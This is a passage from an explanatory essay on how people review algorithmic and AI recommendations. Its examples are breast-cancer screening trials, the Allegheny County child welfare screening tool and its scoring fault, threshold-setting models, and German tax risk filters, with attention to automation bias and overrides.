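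responsiveness = b − f(share of cases flagged so far)

where b is the judge's starting responsiveness and f increases with the share flagged.

Suppose b is 90% and each additional percentage point of cases flagged lowers responsiveness by one point. Suppose also that the judge, working alone, would dismiss every flagged case. If the algorithm flags 100 of 1,000 cases, the judge settles at a responsiveness of 80% and acts on 80 of them. With 400 flags, responsiveness falls to 50% and the judge acts on 200. With 700, it falls to 20% and the judge acts on 140. The most dangerous case is flagged in all three scenarios, but the chance that the judge acts on it falls from 80% to 20%.

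Raji and Liu use the model mainly to criticise trials of algorithms. If judges' responses depend on how many flags they have already seen, a trial that flags 10% of cases may be of little use in predicting how they will respond to a system that flags 40%. In another version of the model, judges instead become more responsive as they see the algorithm's output in a larger share of cases. Because every visa application had a colour, the colours could have been more influential, even as frequent reds made each red less alarming.

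These relationships are based on earlier research in psychology and on alert fatigue, not on measurements of judges. In 2018 an internal Home Office review found that staff had approved 65% of red applications from India and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". The figure doesn't show whether staff had stopped taking red seriously because they saw so much of it, or had correctly approved many low-risk people whom the tool had rated red.

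### When categories work better than scores

Showing reviewers exact scores instead of colours would not necessarily be better. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications, with a $0.10 bonus for each correct answer. They randomly assigned the specialists to five groups. One group had no AI, another saw the AI's exact score, and the other three saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold, which was 30%, 50% or 70% depending on the group.

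The specialists who saw the scores divided into two categories at 50% did best. They were four percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact scores and six points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than the group with exact scores. Dividing the scores at 30% or 70% gave worse results.

A specialist who distrusts an AI can make better decisions when shown a category instead of an exact score. Suppose three applicants have a 55%, 75% and 95% chance of repaying, and a correct approval is worth as much as a correct denial. The specialist should approve all three, but one who distrusts the AI might deny anyone below 65%, and so reject the first applicant on seeing the exact score. If the screen shows only "above 50%", this specialist approves all three, because the average chance in that category is 75%. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best place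 to divide the scores is approximately where a rational person relying only on the AI would switch from denying to approving.

The experiment tested only the effect of showing categories. The Home Office also attached time limits and sign-off rules to its colours, which can distort decisions even if the thresholds are well chosen. The specialists in the experiment had no useful information about repayment that the AI's score did not already reflect, so they did better the more they deferred to it. A visa caseworker may have information the tool lacks, for example from speaking to the applicant's employer. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory allows for people with their own information, but this experiment does not show whether two categories would help a caseworker use that information or encourage them to ignore it.

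## Breast scans that AI has marked as normal

The Home Office never saw how the people it refused would have behaved. Breast screening offers a better check on decisions. If radiologists mark a mammogram (breast X-ray) as normal when the woman has cancer, she may develop symptoms before her next screening appointment, and a cancer registry then records the diagnosis. Researchers can use those records to count missed cancers, even among scans that radiologists gave little attention.

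European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every scan. Fewer than one woman in a hundred turns out to have cancer, and many countries are short of radiologists, so some programmes have begun to use AI to decide which scans need less attention.

### Two thresholds in Germany

The largest study of this kind is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, Vara MG, scores how suspicious a scan looks and applies two thresholds:

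- Scans with very low scores, about 57% of the total, get the tag "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.
- Scans with very high scores, about 1.5%, activate a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the scan without help. If they see nothing suspicious, the software shows an alert, marks the area that led to the high score and asks them to reconsider.
- All other scans carry no mark.

At least one of the two radiologists used the AI software for 260,739 of the women, and neither used it for the other 201,079. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6%. They called back about the same share of women for further tests, 3.7% with the AI and 3.8% without.

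These figures are adjusted because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software, and they could see the tag before choosing. The software had a tab that listed only the "normal" scans, so that radiologists could read them quickly one after another. Some radiologists finished that list and then switched to their usual program for everything else, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the statistical correction. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes Vara MG, tested the correction in several ways and got similar results, but a randomised trial would be more convincing.

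### How carefully radiologists read the "normal" scans

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged "normal", 30 seconds on an unmarked scan and 99 seconds on one that activated the safety net. The averages were 39 seconds for tagged scans and 67 for the rest. Scans of healthy breasts may take less time to read even without a tag. The researchers could not check this because they could measure reading time only in the AI software.

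The software also scored the scans in the comparison group, which allows a more useful comparison:

| Scans the AI classed as normal | AI software used by at least one reader | AI software used by neither |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a conference of radiologists | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Woman called back | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
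| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists did not send fewer of the tagged scans to a conference, as would be expected if they had been approving them without checking. This is only moderately reassuring, because for most women in the AI group just one of the two readers used the AI software. The other reader did not have the AI's results on screen and may have made many of the referrals.

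The last row is more worrying. At the comparison group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among their "normal" scans instead of 20. The tag may have led them to overlook the other 16. But the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the gap. Radiologists' choice of software could also explain it. The usual program had better tools for examining suspicious areas, so a radiologist who saw something odd in a "normal" scan had a reason to switch to it, and the cancer could then have been counted in the comparison group.

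The safety net helped radiologists find far more cancers than the 16 that the tag may have led them to miss. It showed an alert for 2,233 scans that a radiologist had just judged unsuspicious. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second reader might have caught some. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, so they were not rubber-stamping the alerts either. When the paper appeared, it was still unknown how many of those 1,156 women had cancer and how many cancers both readers had missed among the "normal" scans.

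### One reader or two in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women at four sites to AI-supported or standard screening, and its analysis included 105,915 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the detection results. Radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read, so they could not save the easy scans for the AI group.

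The AI system, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of the 7.2% that scored 10. On scans that scored 8 or more, the system could mark suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn these marks on only after reading the scan themselves. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

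| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings. They also often overruled the AI's high-risk ratings. Their instructions were to call back women in the top 1.2% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women.

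Hernström and colleagues deliberately let radiologists see the risk score while they read the scans. They hoped for a "beneficial bias", in which a low score would make readers less inclined to raise false alarms and a high score would make them less likely to miss a cancer. Bolt had worried about much the same effect in visa applications. The effect does less harm in breast screening if the AI picks up signs of cancer that a radiologist would overlook, because the score then contains new evidence. But when a cancer gets a low score, one radiologist now reads the scan instead of two, and that radiologist expects to find nothing.

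### Cancers found between screenings

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the standard group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

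Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the method passed. Screening a million women this way might lead to anywhere from about 600 fewer interval cancers than standard reading to about 300 more, with a best estimate of about 210 fewer.

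Interval cancers avoid the selective-labels problem because their diagnosis does not depend on how carefully anyone examined the scan. A woman who finds a lump goes to her doctor whether the AI gave her scan a score of 2 or 10.

Some interval cancers grow after the scan, though, so they are not reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists found visible signs of cancer in 31%. A similar review of 46 cases, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, classed 17% as clearly missed and another 22% as having small but significant signs. Reviewers who know that a woman had cancer will see things that an ordinary reader would not, so these shares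 may be too high.

If a third of MASAI's 82 interval cancers were visible at screening, radiologists missed about 27, or one for every 2,000 women. Someone who reread 1,000 random scans would more likely than not find no missed cancers. This is why the trial needed more than 100,000 women. It also needed a standard group for comparison, because the count of 82 alone would not show whether the AI had made screening safer or more dangerous.

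Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI support (338 of 420 cancers) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). This difference is hard to interpret because the AI-supported group had 65 more cancers, although two randomly chosen groups of nearly equal size should have about the same number. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have appeared at a later screening or never have caused harm. Finding a cancer one round earlier can still save a life, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

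The published totals do not give separate results for the low-scrutiny group. Dropping the second reader may have caused some cancers there to be missed, while the AI's marks and scores helped radiologists find a larger number elsewhere. Data from Norway's screening programme can be used to estimate roughly where the interval cancers were. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. If MASAI's 82 interval cancers divided the same way, about 37 were among the 3,800 scans with two readers and 45 among the 49,000 or so with one. The chance of an interval cancer would be ten times higher in the high-scrutiny group, but more than half of the cases would be in the low-scrutiny group.

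The Norwegian comparison also shows that judging an AI by the cases people have already caught can be misleading. A newer version gave the top score to a higher share of the cancers found at screening, 93.5%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which was no better than before.

Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is running the same AI on the standard group's scans, which will let them directly compare one reader with two for scans with low scores. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible.

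### When the AI overlooks a cancer

Screening results describe the combined performance of people and AI, so they can improve even if radiologists become worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well people catch these mistakes. Ten experienced readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 scans without AI and reread them six weeks later with AI marks on suspicious areas. In 14 of the 60, the AI had failed to mark a cancer. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also settled on these scans slightly less often.

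When the AI leaves out a mark, nothing prompts the reader to look, as with the silent alarm in Skitka's flight simulator. False marks did not do the same harm. On 14 scans where the AI had marked something harmless, readers correctly passed 39% with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's scan that six of the ten readers wanted to follow up when they read it alone, but only two when they read it with the AI. The AI had marked three areas but rated the most suspicious at 35 out of 100, which may have reassured them.

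The researchers suggest that manufacturers choose thresholds that minimize missed cancers, because radiologists can dismiss false marks. But they warn against adding marks. Scans with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for scans with none.

The study was small, and every reader did the round without AI before the round with it. Nearly a quarter of the scans contained a cancer that the AI had missed, a far higher share than in real screening. Readers in a clinic might do even worse, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

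These results are compatible with MASAI's. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the AI marks 90 of the cancers. A radiologist working alone finds 80% of those 90 and 70% of the other ten, or 79 in total. With the AI, the radiologist finds 90% of the marked cancers but only 40% of the unmarked ones, or 85 in total. The radiologist finds six more cancers overall, but catches only four of the ten that the AI missed, down from seven.

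In the earlier experiment described in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), radiologists saw suggested ratings that were sometimes wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that accuracy among moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% with correct suggestions to 24.8% with wrong ones, nearly as low as among inexperienced readers. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure unaided accuracy. Taib and colleagues' comparison with unaided reading is therefore the better guide to how much harm a wrong AI does.

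### Where to put the thresholds

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) work out how to place two thresholds. In their model, software rejects every case that scores below the lower threshold and accepts every case above the upper one. People review the cases in between, up to a fixed number that the organisation has the capacity to review.

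If a case has a probability p of being positive and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the software's best guess is wrong with probability

min(p, 1 − p)

This is also the gain from a perfect review of the case. This gain is greatest at 50%, so the organisation should start with the cases closest to 50% and widen the range until it runs out of reviewers.

This rule needs adjusting for breast screening, because missing a cancer is much worse than calling back a healthy woman. Muric and Minton leave unequal losses to future work, but the extension is simple. Suppose a needless callback counts as one unit of loss and a missed cancer counts as 99.

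| Chance of cancer | Expected loss if the software passes the scan | Expected loss if it calls the woman back | What a perfect review would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 9.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 49.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 98% | 97.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Review is now most valuable for scans with a 1% chance of cancer. If a review costs 0.05 units, radiologists should read every scan with a chance of cancer between about 0.05% and 95%.

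In PRAIM, radiologists who did not use the AI software found cancer in 0.023% of the scans it had classed as normal. Reading those scans is not worthwhile if a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a needless callback, but it would be if a missed cancer were more than about 215 times as bad. Whether to read them therefore depends on a judgement about how bad a missed cancer is, which data about the software cannot settle.

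Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at a time, with scores clustered near zero, near one or at both ends. With each distribution, lowering the lower threshold increased the share of positive cases found, while moving the upper threshold hardly changed it. The upper threshold had little effect because their measure counts a positive case as found whether a person or the software accepts it. The upper threshold does affect the number of false alarms, which this measure ignores.

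When most scores are close to zero, as in screening, few cases are uncertain, and extra reviewers soon have only near-certain ones left to examine. In PRAIM, if both readers worked at the average speeds recorded in the AI software, they spent about two and a half hours reading for each cancer they found among the scans without a "normal" tag, and about 170 hours for each one among the tagged scans. They called back 95 women with tagged scans for each one who had cancer.

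Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans AI had tagged as normal. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with the actual increase of 17.6%, and callbacks would have been 15% lower than without AI. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read.

Muric and Minton assume that the scores are perfectly calibrated and that reviewers never make mistakes. Calibration is hard to check for the lowest scores, because only 45 cancers are known among the 262,055 scans marked "normal" in PRAIM. Reviewers do make mistakes, and Taib and colleagues found that the number depends partly on what the AI shows them.

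### When a person improves on the AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) propose measuring human performance instead of assuming it. When a well-calibrated AI puts the chance that a statement is true at x, V(x) is the probability that a person who sees this assessment classifies the statement correctly. An organisation can estimate V(x) by showing people the AI's assessments and recording how often their classifications are correct at each value of x.

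The first use of V(x) is to decide what to automate. Software that simply follows the AI is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so the organisation should automate a case when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

When the AI is 98% sure and people who see that figure are right 90% of the time, involving them makes the result worse. A person should decide the cases where the AI is 60% sure and people who see that figure are right 74% of the time.

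The second use is to decide what to show the person. Suppose two kinds of statement are equally common, with assessments of 40% and 80%, and people who see these exact figures are right 70% and 80% of the time, an average of 75%. The organisation could instead tell people only the average assessment, that such statements are true 60% of the time. If people who see that figure are right 70% of the time, so that V(60%) is 70%, showing the exact figures is better. If V(60%) is 78%, hiding them is better, perhaps because people look harder when the AI's assessment is less certain. In general, exact figures are best where the graph of V(x) curves upwards like a bowl, and vaguer information, or none, can be better where it curves downwards like a dome.

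Agarwal and colleagues tested the method by paying people online to judge whether statements were true, with assessments from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first stage they estimated V(x), which was bowl-shaped. In the second they tried five designs on people, and their predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

The best design automated decisions on statements the AI was confident about and sent the rest to people with the AI's assessment. Leaving out the assessment made no measurable difference, because an unsure AI's assessment adds little information. When people had to make every decision, seeing the assessment helped significantly, and showing it in three levels worked about as well as showing exact figures.

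People in this experiment relied on the AI too little, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little harm. They would have scored higher on the statements the AI was sure about if they had simply accepted its answer without review. Agarwal and colleagues point out that automation would also have outperformed every design in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment with loan specialists.

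The method assumes that a person's response to a given assessment does not depend on which other cases they see or how the organisation uses the AI. Raji and Liu's model of judges who tire of warnings assumes the opposite. The method's assumption held up well in a short online task, but it may fail for a radiologist who spends years seeing the tag "normal" on more than half of all scans.

Screening also needs a measure of success other than accuracy, because software that called every scan normal would be right more than 99% of the time and find no cancers. The calculation has to give missed cancers extra weight, which the method allows. V(x) also has to come from cases where the truth is eventually known, which in screening means waiting for interval cancers to be diagnosed.

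The thresholds change when the AI improves. In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The best design would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

In a Spanish trial called AITIC, radiologists did not read low-risk scans. ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* reports that the company's AI, Transpara, classed these scans as normal by itself, while radiologists read the rest twice with AI support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, without negative clinical effects according to the company. In PRAIM, radiologists still found 20 cancers among the scans the AI had tagged as normal, which gave an early sign of what it was missing. When nobody reads the low-risk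 scans, a clinic can learn of missed cancers only after women fall ill or return for their next screening.

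## Child welfare staff who overruled wrong scores in Allegheny County

For more than a year, a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave some families scores that were too low, but child welfare hotline staff investigated many of those families anyway. They coped better than the mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment, who faced a similar failure and found fewer cancers when the AI had not marked them.

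### How the county uses the score

When someone calls the hotline about a child, a call screener gathers information and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation when the caller alleges abuse, but lets the county decide whether to investigate neglect and many other concerns. In August 2016 the county began using a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, to help with these discretionary decisions.

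De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the first version worked:

1. The model read county records about each child and the adults involved, including earlier reports, criminal justice records and use of public services.
2. For each child, it estimated the probability of a later placement in foster care and the probability of another report to the hotline.
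3. It converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20.
4. The screener saw one number, the highest of all these scores.

If any child's foster care score was 18 or more, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". The county then had to investigate unless a supervisor overrode the label and recorded the reasons. Like the Home Office's sign-off rule, this made agreeing less work than disagreeing. But a supervisor already reviewed every discretionary call, so an override did not require finding an extra manager.

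### What screeners knew that the model did not

A screener spends 25 to 35 minutes on an average call and can question the caller about what happened. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), a report by Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, explains that screeners used to rely heavily on the allegation because they had little time to sift through the records. The model could summarise a family's history, but the screener knew more about the current report.

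Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021. One screener had a report with a score of 20 about a boy whose family had a long history with the county. The boy was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in an investigation. In another report, a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's mental health medicine. The tool rated the case low-risk, but the screener wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and had appeared in an earlier report.

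Screeners can also disagree with a score without thinking it is wrong. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) found that staff knew the model predicted something different from what they were trying to decide. The model forecasts events over two years, whereas a screener may be asking whether there is food in the house today.

### What staff did with the wrong scores

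When the software fetched a family's records, some queries returned zero instead of the real value, so the model could miss part of the family's history. Most of the resulting errors made the score too low. Screeners did not know about this fault, but they could open the same records and see the right values.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated from corrected data. They used calls from January 2015 to December 2017, both before and after the county introduced the tool. They left out calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. This left 11,802 calls, with 27,575 records of individual children.

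If staff had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated calls with similar displayed scores at similar rates, whether or not those scores were correct. They did not:

| Calls after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all others | About 30% |
| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
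| Displayed as mandatory, but only because of the fault | 57% |

Whatever score they saw, staff investigated about the same share of calls that should have been mandatory to investigate, even when the displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Except among the highest scores, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls that had correctly received the same score. They usually investigated even when a call had the mandatory label only because its score was wrong. One explanation is that staff would rather visit a family unnecessarily than leave a child in danger. Another is that a low score is easier to doubt when the file contains a long history of reports.

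Staff did take the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but among calls whose correct score would have made investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The comparison shows that many decisions depended on something besides the displayed score, so they were not rubber-stamped. It does not show that anyone noticed a wrong score, because a screener who read the file and never looked at the score would also investigate families with serious histories more often. A correct score is only the forecast the model would have made with the right data, and does not show whether a child was in danger. Some recalculated scores also used information that changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was, though De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this mattered less than the false zeros.

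### Why these reviewers did better

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff benefited from having the original records and from having learned to make decisions without a score. If the second explanation is right, people hired after the tool was introduced should have done worse.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, used data on 76 screeners to compare how closely newer and experienced staff followed the score. Eleven had worked regularly both before and after the tool arrived, 16 had started afterwards, and the other 49 were mostly temporary staff. The study adjusted for the details of each case and found that newer screeners followed the score slightly more closely. Each extra point was associated with a 1.1 percentage point higher chance of investigation among newer screeners and a 0.8 point higher chance among experienced ones.

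But the newer screeners were no worse at compensating for the fault. Among calls without the mandatory label, those with a score that was too low were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to be investigated than those for which the same score was correct. The difference was similar in all three groups. Screeners therefore do not seem to need personal experience of working without the tool to compensate for its errors, although the newer ones worked alongside experienced colleagues and did not make the final decisions.

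Screeners' access to independent information is a better explanation, because the fault changed the score but left the records intact. The doctors who missed the failure of the heart-sound classifier had only a short recording to judge from. The hotline tool also showed no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a list of the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records.

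Decisions also matched the displayed scores more closely once the scores were correct. In Cheng and Chouldechova's data on Black and white children, each additional score point was associated with an increase in the chance of investigation of 0.6 percentage points during the fault and 1.9 percentage points after the repair. However, the county had introduced a new version of the model shortly before the repair, so the repair may not explain the whole change.

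Staff also had the authority to disagree with the tool. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors decided against investigating 21% of children with a mandatory label. But some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, according to a research review by Allegheny County DHS (2024).

### When an override improves a decision

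Frequent overrides do not necessarily improve decisions. Suppose a model gives the right recommendation on 800 of 1,000 calls, and staff override 150 recommendations. If they choose those 150 at random, they correct about 30 errors and create about 120, so accuracy falls from 80% to about 71%. If 100 of the 150 recommendations were wrong, accuracy rises to 85%. When all mistakes are equally bad, overrides help only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases that staff override.

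Investigation outcomes suggest that staff chose well which calls to investigate. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Investigators do not see the score, so their judgement is a partly blind check on the staff's choices. But there are no investigation outcomes for families whom staff chose not to investigate, which is the selective-labels problem again.

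Cheng and colleagues tried to compare staff with the tool directly by imagining a rule that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. They counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. A decision not to investigate was correct if neither happened. By this measure, the rule was right for 51.0% of children and staff were right for 46.5%.

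The county then supplied updated data and advised the researchers to exclude different cases. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite, with the rule right 48.4% of the time and staff 50.4%. The researchers concluded that the data could not show which was more accurate. The measure is also flawed because an investigation can lead to a foster care placement, so the decision to investigate affects the outcome used to judge it.

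One result that held up in the reanalysis was that the racial gap in investigations was smaller under staff decisions than under the rule. Under the rule, 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The rule would also have led to more investigations overall, but in the original data the gap was smaller under staff at every threshold the researchers tried. Overrides therefore made the treatment of the two groups more similar, but this does not show that they made decisions more accurate.

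Before-and-after comparisons alone can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a Stanford comparison of about 31,000 children before the tool with about 20,000 after it. The chance that the county opened a case after investigating a discretionary report fell by 20% between the two periods. It also fell by 18.4% for abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the tool predicts, so other policy changes probably caused most of the decline.

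A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado gives stronger evidence. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) randomly varied whether teams of social workers could consult the tool when deciding whether to investigate a family, with a sample of 4,681. Children whose teams had access had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although those teams did not investigate more families overall. Hospital admissions are a useful measure because the child welfare agency does not decide who is admitted.

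Most of the benefit came in complex cases, and the teams did not improve simply by investigating more children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool drew their attention to information it did not contain, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to rely on modelling because they could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide. The trial randomised access to the tool, not whether staff followed it, so it does not measure the effect of individual overrides.

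### Rejecting good advice

People may also disregard an algorithm's advice after seeing that it can be wrong, even when the algorithm is more accurate than human judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied this tendency, called algorithm aversion, in forecasting, where even a good model makes visible mistakes. They also cite evidence that giving people some control over an algorithm's output makes them more willing to use it.

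In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova describe testing whether that control also improves accuracy. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's maths test results from short profiles. Participants could get advice from a statistical model or from other people, which gave almost identical estimates. When participants had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% chose the model. Letting them adjust it raised that share by seven percentage points.

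The students' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to change the estimate by less. Human control made the algorithm more popular but did not reliably prevent large errors. The students had no expertise in the task and only a short profile to go on, whereas a hotline screener could question the caller and read the family's records. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against overrides by people with little extra information than against overrides by trained staff who have a lot.

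Some overrides in Allegheny may still have come from algorithm aversion. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they did not know how the model calculated its scores, and some reran it with slightly different data to find out. Several thought it gave higher scores to families on welfare. However, according to a county document cited by Cheng and colleagues, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families. The staff could still have been partly right, because families on welfare may have other records that raise their scores. But a screener who wrongly assumes that a score is inflated may dismiss an accurate warning.

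### Changes since the fault

The wrong scores stopped in December 2017 according to Cheng and colleagues, but in February 2019 according to Cheng and Chouldechova. The county introduced a second version of the model in December 2018, according to Allegheny County DHS (2019). This version no longer predicts repeat reports, which can result from a feud between parents as well as from real danger. In October 2026, the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use.

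Staff can correct a missing record more easily than a problem in the model's design. HRDAG (2023), a group that analyses human rights data, reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the US Justice Department became concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. A screener who opens such a family's file would find the same records that raised the score.

The rules for using the score have also changed. In the version Allegheny County DHS described in 2024, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number when the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16. It shows a "low-risk protocol" label when the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. The software preselects an investigation for households labeled high-risk and no investigation for those labeled low-risk, though supervisors regularly override both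 defaults.

The new low-risk default matters because staff had been most successful at catching scores that were too low. Under the first version, they investigated about 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores, and the software did not preselect "no investigation" for those calls. If a similar fault occurred now, the software would label some of the affected families low-risk and preselect that decision. The evidence from 2016 and 2017 cannot show whether staff would overrule the default as often.

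The county also planned to tell screeners which kinds of override tend to improve decisions and which tend to make them worse. To judge overrides for families it does not investigate, the county would need data on outcomes from outside the agency, such as the hospital records that Grimon and Mills used.

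## Random checks of tax returns required by German law

Allegheny County's investigations do not show whether it was right to leave other families alone. A tax office can more easily check its decisions to skip returns, because it can pick some of those returns at random and examine them in full. German law requires tax offices to do this. However, auditors have found that officials often check the randomly chosen returns no more carefully than any others, so this safeguard can also be reduced to rubber-stamping.

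### How a return passes without an official

Germany's 16 states run its tax offices. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by the audit office of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, describes how they handle an income tax return:

1. A program called a risk filter compares the data in the return with a set of rules.
2. If it finds nothing to check, the office can issue the tax assessment electronically without any official having read the return.
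3. If it finds a possible problem, such as a new type of claim or an amount far from last year's, it shows an official a note about that item.
4. The official generally checks only the items with notes.

One return can therefore contain both a deduction that gets careful review and another that gets none.

In Berlin, software alone handled 4.35% of income tax cases in 2016 and 25.34% in 2024, according to Senatsverwaltung für Finanzen's *Wie holen wir die mehr als 800 Millionen Euro echte Steuerschulden rein* (2025). In Baden-Württemberg, the share reached 18% in 2025. The state's finance ministry told parliament in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026) that its filter does not use AI. In North Rhine-Westphalia, four offices began testing an AI tool that looks for returns that need no check in May 2025, and four more joined in October,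 according to IWW's *Nordrhein-Westfalen weitet Pilotprojekt aus*.

### What an early filter let through

The federal audit office examined how the filters worked on 2009 returns at seven tax offices. Bundesrechnungshof's *Bericht nach § 99 der Bundeshaushaltsordnung über den Vollzug der Steuergesetze* (2012) gives these results for common work-related deductions:

| Deduction | Claims the filter passed | Passed claims with doubtful details | Flagged claims that officials mishandled |
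|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 76% | 52% | 60% |
| Work equipment and other expenses | 85% | 60% | 68% |
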